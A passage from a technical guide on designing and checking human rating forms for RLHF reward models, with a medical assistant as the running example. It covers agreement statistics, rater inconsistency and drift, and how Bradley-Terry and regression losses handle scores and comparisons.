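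The study's form offered "about the same" but had no way to record that both replies were bad. This may not matter for training the reward model, since the difference in quality is zero whether the two replies are equally bad or equally good, but it matters a great deal to anyone who uses the data to decide whether the assistant is safe.

Adding "both bad" to the list of options solves only half the problem. A rater who thinks that both replies are dangerous, but that A is less so, would have to give up either the warning or the preference. A separate question about whether each reply is acceptable keeps both:

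| Rater's opinion | One question with ties | Comparison plus an acceptability question |
|---|---|---|
| Both are good, with no real difference | about the same | about the same, both acceptable |
| Both omit the same danger | about the same | about the same, neither acceptable |
| Both are dangerous, A less so | A slightly better | A slightly better, neither acceptable |
| A is safe, B is dangerous | A much better | A much better, only A acceptable |

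Raters also need a way to say that they can't judge. Someone who doesn't know whether ibuprofen affects blood pressure may press "about the same", but that isn't evidence that the replies are equally good. An "I can't tell" button lets the team send the pair to a pharmacist.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Graded options still don't show how important a difference is. "Much better" could describe a reply that corrects dangerous advice, or one that answers a trivial question far more elegantly. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. This measure is cardinal, meaning that the size of the differences between amounts is informative, as well as their order.

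In Whitfill and Slocum's example, model A corrects a dangerous error in one medical answer, which is worth 100 units to one developer, and model B improves the style of two other answers, which is worth 0.2 units each. B wins two comparisons out of three, but A is far more useful to that developer. A second developer might prefer the same reply on each prompt but care more about style. Both developers would produce identical comparison data, so any training method would select the same model for both, and it would be the wrong model for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that no method can always find the best model from comparisons alone.

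The Bradley–Terry model still assigns almost the same gap to removing an obvious spelling mistake as to removing dangerous advice. It estimates the gap from vote shares, and nearly everyone prefers the better reply in both cases.

To test the idea, Whitfill and Slocum built CardinalPrefs, a dataset of more than 25,000 such judgements by five labellers on pairs of chat replies. The labellers said naming an amount took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing a reply. In a simplified experiment, labellers chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. A method that used their payments picked the model they preferred in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for a method that used only their choices.

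Training a real chat model produced a smaller benefit. On held-out pairs, the payment-trained and comparison-trained models favoured the better reply almost equally often (51.6 and 51.1 per cent). When the researchers weighted the pairs by payment, the gap was wider (56.7 against 52.8 per cent). On differences of style, the payment-trained model did worse (55.6 against 66.7 per cent), as the argument predicts if training shifts effort from style to substance.

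One objection is that the labellers stated an amount but never paid it, and people often name larger sums when no money changes hands. The theory also assumes that each extra pound is worth the same to a labeller, however much they have already offered. Finally, labellers are deciding what to offer on behalf of someone else, so a healthy labeller may offer little to correct advice that matters only to people with high blood pressure.

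Raters also use money differently, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. This removes the effects of wealth and generosity, but it can also remove real differences in how much the improvements matter. If one rater sees mostly dangerous medical errors and another mostly spelling mistakes, correcting either kind will look equally important after the division. Raters should therefore see similar mixtures of prompts, or at least some of the same prompts.

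The impossibility result rules out only a method that works for every possible set of preferences, and comparisons still led to the right model in most of the 401 cases. The proof covers data that record only which reply won. Graded options or a question about acceptability would add some of the missing information.

For medical replies, the team could measure importance without mentioning money by asking, "What is the worst likely result if the user gets the other reply?" The options might be no practical difference, a wasted appointment, avoidable discomfort and serious harm. Raters would find these outcomes easier to relate to the ibuprofen question than a price. The developers would still have to decide for themselves how many wasted appointments are as bad as one case of serious harm.

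## Checking reliability and validity in a pilot and during collection

Before paying for thousands of ratings, the medical team can try its form on a few dozen replies. This pilot should show whether raters understand the questions, whether they agree with one another and with their own earlier answers, and whether their scores reflect caution and directness or something else.

### A pilot in five steps

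1. Interview a few raters. Ask each to score some replies aloud, explain every score, and say what "cautious" means.
2. Have several raters score the same replies independently, for example six raters and 60 replies that cover the full range of each quality.
3. Show each rater about 20 of those replies again a week later, in a different order.
4. Reword some questions without changing their meaning, and check whether the answers change.
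5. Include pairs of replies that differ in one known quality, such as a single added warning.

The interviews come first because later checks can miss a misunderstanding. One rater may judge caution by the number of warnings and another by hesitant phrases such as "I'm not sure", and each may do so consistently for months. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which raters can take to mean informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on. For the most thorough checks, it recommends interviewing 10 to 20 raters.

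*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows how the second and third steps work together. Raters judged how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. The low figure seems more likely to result from each rater having a stable but different idea of what counts as similar meaning than from carelessness. Raters gave stable answers when the same pairs came back much later in reverse order, and in that second round they gave identical responses a 5 in 15 of 16 judgements. An interview could have revealed how their ideas of similar meaning differed.

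During full collection, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. They also suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Even at 8 per cent, a rater would have to judge about 190 items to reach 15 repeats, so a short pilot needs a higher share. Twenty repeats still give only a rough estimate of a rater's consistency. A rater who gives the same answer 80 per cent of the time in the long run could easily do so on anywhere from 12 to 19 of the 20. That is enough to identify very erratic raters, but not to rank the others.

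Rewording a question takes more care than repeating it, because new wording can change the meaning. "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" mean the same thing, but changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a second criterion. If the team randomly assigns raters to one version or the other, it can measure how much the wording changes the average rating. To find out whether individual raters change their answers, the team has to give the same people both versions in separate sessions. Reversed items instead test for acquiescence.

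The edited pairs test whether the scale can detect a known difference. If adding "ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure" doesn't raise the caution score, either the definition omits warnings or the scale is too coarse. The same pairs can reveal a halo effect.

### Choosing a measure of agreement

The percentage of identical answers is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance when one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

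$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater gave the same mix of answers but assigned them at random.

Correcting for chance can produce a kappa of 0 even when annotators almost always agree. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of how assistants use remembered preferences, two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5 per cent of pairs, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5 per cent, so kappa was 0. On another question, where more than one answer was common, 99.25 per cent agreement gave a kappa of 0.985. A kappa of 0 can therefore mean that almost every item in the sample called for the same answer. The team should report the percentage as well, and choose pilot replies that call for a range of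 answers.

The right statistic depends on the type of answer and on who judged what. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban gives rules that amount to the following:

| Data | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| The same two raters put every reply into unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two raters use an ordered scale | weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more, or Krippendorff's alpha |
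| Raters vary, but each reply gets the same number of category judgements | Fleiss' kappa |
| The number of ratings varies between replies | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Raters give numerical scores with roughly equal steps | intraclass correlation, or Krippendorff's alpha |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The user chooses how to measure disagreement, so the difference between a 1 and a 5 can count for more than the difference between a 1 and a 2. Caban selected 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, and 26 of them reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance.

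The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies. Suppose three raters score four replies for caution from 1 to 7:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Reply B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Reply C | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Reply D | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

1. Rater 1 scores one point below average and Rater 3 one point above. Predict each score from the reply's average and the rater's leniency. Eight predictions are exact and four miss by one point. The squared misses add up to 4, and dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) gives a random-error variance of 0.67.
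2. The raters' averages have a variance of 1. Random error contributes 0.67/4, or 0.17, which leaves 0.83 for leniency.
3. The replies' averages have a variance of 1.67. Random error contributes 0.67/3, or 0.22, which leaves 1.44 for differences between the replies.

There are now two ways to finish the calculation:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1.44}{1.44 + 0.67} = 0.68 \qquad \text{absolute agreement} = \frac{1.44}{1.44 + 0.83 + 0.67} = 0.49$$

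The first ignores leniency and the second counts it as error. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing the different forms and comparing them, because a consistency figure above the absolute one reveals systematic differences between raters. If the same person scores both replies in a pair and the team uses only the order, consistency is the relevant figure. If the team will compare scores with a release threshold, it needs absolute agreement. (Four replies are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but far too few for a real estimate.)

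Researchers often don't report which form of the intraclass correlation coefficient they used. *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* (Qin, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) found no consensus on the right formula for repeated measurements, so the team should publish its formula with the result. It should also say whether the figure describes one rater or an average, and give a confidence interval.

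There is no consensus on what counts as a good result either. Koo and Li's guideline classes an intraclass correlation below 0.5 as poor and one above 0.9 as excellent, as summarised in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban sets a minimum alpha that rises with the consequences, from 0.67 for exploratory work to 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for decisions about deployment. The last two are Caban's own proposals, but they are reasonable targets.

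### What extra raters can and cannot fix

If single ratings are unreliable, the team can average several. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of $k$ raters from the reliability $r$ of one:

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters as $kr/(1 + (k-1)r)$, where $r$ is the reliability of one rater. It holds because averaging divides the variance of the raters' independent errors by $k$ and leaves everything they share unchanged. If one rater has a reliability of 0.3, the average of three has a reliability of 0.9/1.6, or about 0.56, and the average of ten has 3/3.7, or about 0.81. Reaching 0.9 would take 21 raters.

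The formula also explains some very high published figures. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored AI responses, and the average correlation between two of them was 0.967. The formula gives 0.996 for all nine together, which is the intraclass correlation the study reports. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI responses, split its human judgements into random halves and found that the preferences estimated from each half correlated at 0.966 or more. That figure applies to the combined preferences. A team that collects one vote per pair gets the reliability of a single rater, even if the averages of a large group would agree closely.

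A high $r_k$ can hide a serious bias, because averaging does not remove errors that raters share. Suppose 30 per cent of the variance in single scores is common to all raters. Then $r_k$ is the same whether all of that 30 per cent reflects true caution, or true caution accounts for 10 per cent and a shared liking for formal medical vocabulary accounts for the other 20 per cent.

| Raters averaged | Reliability in both cases | Correlation with true caution, no shared bias | Correlation with true caution, with shared bias |
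|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| very many | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

Any statistic based on agreement would be the same in both cases. With the bias, scores would correlate with true caution at only 0.58, even with an unlimited number of raters. A pair of responses edited to differ only in vocabulary would reveal the bias.

### How HelpSteer2 raised its agreement

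Wang and colleagues report weighted kappa at three stages of work on HelpSteer2:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After removing disputed replies | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues say the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 came from working with the annotation company on how annotators read the guidelines. For example, they clarified whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation and how to judge helpfulness when the user's instructions are unclear.

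According to the paper, though, selection had already begun by then. When three annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more scored the reply, and the team kept the three scores that agreed most. If the five scores were 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, the team would keep three zeros. Replies had an average of 3.41 annotators, which implies that about a fifth of replies needed the extra two. The company also removed annotators who often disagreed with others.

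Keeping only the three ratings that agree most can produce agreement even when raters answer at random. If five raters answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three answers will always match, so the three that are kept will agree perfectly on every reply. The inflation in HelpSteer2 must be much smaller, because it uses a 0-to-4 scale and only a fifth of replies are affected, but the published figures don't show how large it is.

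The last step removed replies whose helpfulness raters disagreed about. It raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness but by only 0.012 for verbosity, while the earlier improvements raised kappa for verbosity by 0.194. If the earlier selection of scores also depended mainly on helpfulness, it can't account for much of that 0.194 gain, so the clearer guidelines probably helped a good deal. A better test would randomly assign raters to the old or new guidelines and keep every answer.

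The final 0.791 was calculated only on replies where annotators had already agreed to within two points. It overstates how reliably they would score a new reply, because the new reply might be one the team would have discarded. The medical team should either calculate agreement before removing any replies or apply its finished guidelines to a fresh batch. It should also publish the share of replies it discards.

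Wang and colleagues chose Cohen's kappa because their roughly 1,000 annotators rarely shared many items. Under Caban's rules, this is a reason to use Krippendorff's alpha instead, because kappa assumes that the same two raters rate every item. The choice of statistic probably matters less here than the selection.

### Measuring each quality in two ways

Agreement between different methods is better evidence of validity than agreement between raters. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a multitrait–multimethod table of correlations between several qualities, each measured in several ways. The medical team could measure caution and directness with scores from one group of raters and comparisons from another. A Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into a number for each reply. Since raters compare replies to the same question, the team should correlate the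 results within questions.

Here is an invented result, with reliabilities in brackets:

| | Caution, score | Directness, score | Caution, comparison | Directness, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, score | (0.80) | | | |
| Directness, score | 0.48 | (0.75) | | |
| Caution, comparison | 0.57 | 0.04 | (0.80) | |
| Directness, comparison | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.08 | (0.75) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) sets out Campbell and Fiske's criteria. The reliabilities should be the highest figures in the table, as they are here. Two measures of the same quality should correlate clearly, and they do, at 0.57 for caution and 0.43 for directness. Those correlations should also be higher than the ones between different qualities measured by different methods, which are 0.04 and 0.05.

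The last and strictest criterion is that two measures of one quality should correlate more strongly than two qualities measured by the same method. The scores for caution and directness correlate at 0.48. Caution meets the criterion because its scores and comparisons correlate at 0.57, but directness fails because its scores and comparisons correlate at only 0.43. The comparisons for caution and directness are almost unrelated (0.08), so the 0.48 probably comes from how people use the scoring form, for example from leniency or a halo effect. The team could subtract each rater's average from their scores and see whether the correlation falls.

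*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used a similar table for personality tests given to models. It required the correlation between two measures of the same trait to exceed the related correlations between different traits by more than 0.40 on average. In the invented table, the correlations between the two methods give a margin of about 0.53 for caution and 0.39 for directness, so directness narrowly fails this rule too.

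The table can reveal only errors that the two methods don't share. If formal vocabulary makes a reply look cautious on both forms, it raises the 0.57 and looks like evidence of validity. A third method should be as different as possible from these two, such as a pharmacist's count of the relevant warnings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* uses human ratings as the main standard for models' behaviour for a similar reason, since model judges might share biases with the models they judge.

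### Do raters have a preference to measure?

All of these checks assume that a rater holds some opinion of the reply. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often false. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion and answered anyway. The position paper divides responses into four kinds, with examples from PRISM's slider scores:

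| Kind | What happens | Example of one person's scores | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion but has to answer | a routine greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | improve the question and interpret with care |
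| Measurement artefact | The form or inattention produces the answer | a reply that merely repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | repair the form or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater holds a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | a reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | use for training |

The researchers looked for pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had judged, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9 per cent), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent). The researchers then examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference.

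The 15-point criterion is easy to meet. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. If those shifts follow a bell curve, about a third of them exceed one standard deviation, so the criterion would flag many pairs even if people held stable opinions and merely placed the slider imprecisely. A better method, suggested in an appendix to the paper, is to have raters repeat some clear cases, measure how much their scores normally vary, and set the limit well above that.

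Similar prompts are also not identical items. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same reply, and people can reasonably score different replies differently. Even the 44 exact matches may have come from conversations with different earlier turns. The researchers studied only inconsistent cases and assigned the four labels by judging whether a stable preference was plausible. So the 25 non-attitudes don't mean that 57 per cent of human feedback reflects no opinion.

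The problem is greater in *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harm of 150 possible user requests to an AI on a scale from 0 to 100. A language model had written 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and the final set could include two of them, so similar requests may differ in harm by design. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of their seven pairs differed meaningfully. For two requests about school records, raters scored the more intrusive one 23 points higher on average, as expected, but the count of 240 includes gaps like that as inconsistency.

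The three pairs that they considered equivalent give better evidence. In 16.7 per cent of cases, the same person's scores for the two versions were more than 30 points apart. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average score was 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other. Raters may have seen a real difference, since only the first mentioned ignoring alarms. Two requests about finding weaknesses in an app had almost the same average (48.2 and 49.3), but 22.2 per cent of raters still gave them scores more than 30 points apart. That looks more like unstable judgement, though it is only one pair of prompts.

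### What removing inconsistent raters changes

The paper reports that filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of PluriHarms prompts. The researchers measured each rater's consistency by dividing the variation in their scores within a topic by the variation in random sets of their scores, rather than by using the 15-point criterion. They then split the raters at the median, and the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average.

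They simulated small projects by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking the majority view of whether a prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, using only the consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent), and using only the inconsistent half changed it for 11. On these figures, removing the inconsistent raters changed about one label in nine, although the paper's discussion gives nearly one in five. The published figure of 18.6 per cent seems to match only the sum of the two counts, 28 out of 150, which would be the share of prompts on which the two halves disagree if no prompt changed in both.

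Filtering raters by this measure may also favour people who react to the topic and ignore the details. Suppose five requests about drugs range from harmless to dangerous. One rater gives all of them 90, and another gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If their scores vary equally overall, the first rater looks more consistent, although the second distinguishes better between the requests. This bias could also explain why the "consistent" half scored requests as more harmful.

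Filtering also changes whose opinions count. Li, Mire and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, while people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that these traits hardly predict raters' scores on their inconsistency measure, so the filter may not remove many more people from one group than from another. It still removes more of the permissive opinions.

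A useful control would be to remove a random half of the raters many times and count how many labels change. Some would change, because about 64 per cent of the prompts came from the three middle levels of harm, where a majority of five can easily go either way. The medical team should run this control before it filters out any raters, and compare the backgrounds and average scores of the raters it would remove with those of the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether their filters improve a reward model, but their case for including repeated items doesn't depend on that.

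### Watching for drift during collection

Raters who pass every check in a pilot can still change later as they get tired, develop shortcuts, or respond to new instructions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that prolonged stress or distressing material may also change raters, making them prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They cite evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, but there is little direct evidence about people who compare chat replies.

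They show how such an effect could survive averaging. If 20 per cent of judgements come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive reply, the overall preference moves by 3 points, however many people vote. Shared working conditions also make raters less informative as a group. For raters in groups of $n$ whose judgements correlate at $\rho$ within a group, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

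$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. The margin of error on an evenly split vote rises from about 3 percentage points to 14, which makes a 3-point shift very hard to detect. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation for this kind of work.

The proposed audit would look for preferences that drift within a session, change for many raters at once, or shift most on sensitive topics. If the drift disappears after accounting for changes in topics, models and guidelines, the hypothesis loses support. Four of the paper's five predictions concern the replies of finished models. The only one directly about raters is that their preference for unconditional support grows with exposure to distressing content, and testing it requires records that companies keep private.

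The planned pilot would also measure replies, comparing three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, on 200 prompts. It would keep a measure only if its kappa is above 0.6 or its intraclass correlation is above 0.7. GPT-4o, a language model, supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons used in Tulu's training, so the pilot could show that the measures work but not that stressed people affected the replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this, and they present no data yet.

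The medical team can test for drift more directly by including the same set of replies throughout the project. It can randomly place some of them after a run of distressing conversations and others after routine ones. Any average difference between the two placements must come from the preceding work or from chance, because the replies are the same. The team should also log the time, the order of items and every change to the guidelines. If the average caution score for the same ibuprofen reply rises from 4.1 in March to 4.6 in June, a similar rise for new replies may not reflect any change in the assistant.

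## Turning ratings into a reward without passing on their errors

Once the medical team trusts its ratings, it has to train a reward model on them. Training needs a loss, a formula that measures how far the model's outputs are from the raters' judgements. The developers adjust the model to make the average loss as small as possible. Every loss relies on assumptions about the scale, and if those are wrong, the reward model learns the resulting errors as if they were part of the raters' opinions.

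### A loss for scores and a loss for comparisons

For scores, the usual choice is regression with a squared error. If $s$ is the rater's score and $r$ is the model's output, the loss is

$$(r - s)^2$$

The output that minimises this loss is the average score that raters would give. The formula therefore assumes equal steps between the options, so mistaking a 1 for a 2 is penalised as much as mistaking a 4 for a 5, even if the step from "not at all cautious" to "slightly cautious" matters far more to a patient. It also assumes that a 4 means the same from every rater, and averaging hides split opinions. A team that doubts the steps are equal can use an ordinal model, which estimates where each option begins but needs plenty of ratings in every option.

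For comparisons, the loss depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the winner's reward and the loser's:

$$-\ln \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2025) derives the reward model's loss from the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The loss is 0.69 when the two replies have equal rewards, 0.31 when the preferred reply's reward is higher by 1, and 0.05 when it is higher by 3.

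The Bradley-Terry loss does not assume that rating steps are equally spaced, but it makes other assumptions, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out. It assumes that each reply has one fixed value, and that each rater adds a personal bias to the value of each reply and picks the one with the higher total. It also assumes that the difference between a rater's two biases is random, centred on zero and unrelated to the difference in any other comparison. A taste that most raters share violates this last assumption, and the model then learns a score that combines the reply's value with that shared taste.

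### Using the strength of a preference

If raters also say how much better the winner is, the loss can include a strength $m$, for example 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Meta put $m$ inside the formula for Llama 2, and NVIDIA later tried putting it outside:

$$\text{margin: } -\ln \sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad\qquad \text{scaled: } -m \ln \sigma(\Delta)$$

With a reward gap of 1, the three versions give these losses:

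| Loss | "Slightly better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Margin | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| Scaled | 0.31 | 0.94 |

The margin version treats the labels as distances in units of reward, so "much better" means a gap three times as large as "slightly better". The rough estimate from the repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was closer to twice as large. The scaled version counts a "much better" as three votes and doesn't treat the labels as distances.

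Those extra votes can change the winner. Suppose 60 per cent of raters find reply A slightly better and 40 per cent find reply B much better. The ordinary loss puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The scaled loss counts each "much better" three times, which puts B ahead by ln(3 × 0.4/0.6), or 0.69. B should win if it corrects a dangerous omission, but not if its supporters call every reply they prefer "much better".

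### Both formats on the same replies

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, were the first to compare the two approaches directly on matched data. Annotators scored two replies to each prompt from 0 to 4 on the five HelpSteer2 qualities. They then chose among six degrees of preference, with no option for a tie, or marked both replies as invalid. The researchers averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair. They dropped the 10 per cent of pairs on which even those three differed by more than two points, and the 22 per cent whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.489 before any of this selection and 0.878 after it.

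They trained every reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse reply:

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 |
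| Helpfulness regression first, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the raters recorded. The difference between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to favour either format, since it would be about nine prompts if every prompt counted equally.

But the design made a large difference unlikely, because the same annotators gave the scores and then, straight afterwards, the preferences. The preferences may therefore partly repeat the scores (the two correlated at 0.90). Different people judging in separate sessions, as in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, disagreed far more. When two replies had the same helpfulness score, annotators still leaned consistently towards one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases, so the preferences added some information. That may be why the combination did best.

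RewardBench also can't test the main advantage of scores, because it only measures whether a model can pick the better of two replies. The regression models' outputs mostly stay between 0 and 4, and each number keeps its meaning from the guidelines. The outputs of the best Bradley–Terry model ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and you can't tell from a −5 whether a reply is safe. This difference matters to a team that wants to discard every reply below a minimum standard.

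### What later tests found

The near-tie disappeared with smaller models. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 models of up to about 10 billion parameters on the same two datasets in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. Regression scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of them, often by a wide margin. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.2 with regression and 68.7 with the Bradley–Terry loss.

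This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format either. The Bradley–Terry models were trained only on which response was preferred, not how strongly. They made one pass over fewer than 7,000 pairs, while the regression models made two passes over the scores. Ahrabian and colleagues also used preference pairs to choose the regression models' weights for the five qualities, so those models drew on both formats. Many of the Bradley–Terry models scored below 60, where guessing would give 50, which suggests that they hadn't learned much from so few pairs.

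With more comparisons, the order can reverse, so that comparisons produce the better reward model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 40,000 comparisons from another dataset and reached 64.2 on RewardBench, compared with 55.8 for regression on HelpSteer2 scores. When they trained one model on both kinds of data, with an output for each, the comparison output rose to 71.0 and the score output to 65.4. So the evidence is stronger for combining the formats than for the claim that they are equal.

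A benchmark of this kind also probably cannot settle the matter. In Lian, Zhong and colleagues' *SoliReward* (2025), a study of AI-generated video, two reward models picked the better video almost equally often (77.6 and 78.3 per cent of the time). Yet video generators trained with them scored 0.17 and 0.33 on a measure of motion quality, compared with −0.10 before training. The more successful reward model had also learned from ties between acceptable videos, which kept it from giving a few of them extremely high rewards. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank replies correctly. That is enough for picking the best of several replies, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between rewards.

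Annotators in Lian and colleagues' study agreed more when they passed or failed one video at a time than when they compared two (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 versus 0.35). In the paintings study, annotators agreed more on comparisons than on scores from 1 to 5, which is one more reason to run a pilot instead of relying on a general rule.

### From the screen to the trained model

A reward model can also learn habits that come from the form's layout. The best evidence is still the tweet experiment, although it trained classifiers instead of reward models. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a screen for labelling the same 3,000 tweets, with three people labelling each tweet in each version. They then trained a separate set of language classifiers on each version's labels and tested them all on labels pooled from the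 five versions. In the table, accuracy is the average of the success rates on tweets with and without the label.

| Version of the screen | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Accuracy, offensive | Accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
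| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

On the single screen, people could finish a tweet with one click, which may explain why that screen produced a low share of labels. When people went through all their tweets twice, the group that had a given label second applied it less often than the group that had it first, possibly because of fatigue.

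The effect carried over to the classifiers. For offensive language, classifiers trained on two-screen labels largely agreed with one another (alpha of 0.86 to 0.90) but agreed less with the single-screen classifiers (0.68 to 0.75). The pattern was less consistent for hate speech, and one of the two-screen versions produced the least accurate classifiers. Kern and colleagues didn't repeat any version with new annotators, so some of the smaller differences may come from the annotators rather than the screen design.

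No formula can correct the labels, because nobody knows whether 52 or 59 per cent is closer to the truth. The developers of a reward model have the same problem if they have used only one form.

### How a halo effect changes the weights

Suppose the medical team wants accuracy and tone to count equally, so it sets the reward to half the accuracy score plus half the tone score. Its raters judge tone correctly, but a friendly tone raises their accuracy scores:

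$$\text{rated accuracy} = \text{accuracy} + 0.6 \times \text{tone}$$

Substituting this into the reward gives

$$0.5 \times (\text{accuracy} + 0.6 \times \text{tone}) + 0.5 \times \text{tone} = 0.5 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.8 \times \text{tone}$$

Tone now counts 1.6 times as much as accuracy, although the team's settings still show equal weights. A reply with 4 for true accuracy and 2 for tone should get the same reward as a reply with 3 for both, but the first gets 3.6 and the second gets 3.9.

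If the team knows that the halo is 0.6, it can correct for it by lowering the weight on tone from 0.5 to 0.2, which makes the total half accuracy and half tone. To estimate the halo, the team needs pairs of replies that differ only in tone.

### Why optimisation enlarges the error

A tone bias does limited damage among ordinary replies, because friendly and curt ones roughly balance out. It does more damage in training, which favours the replies with the highest rewards, because those are more likely to have a large error in their favour.

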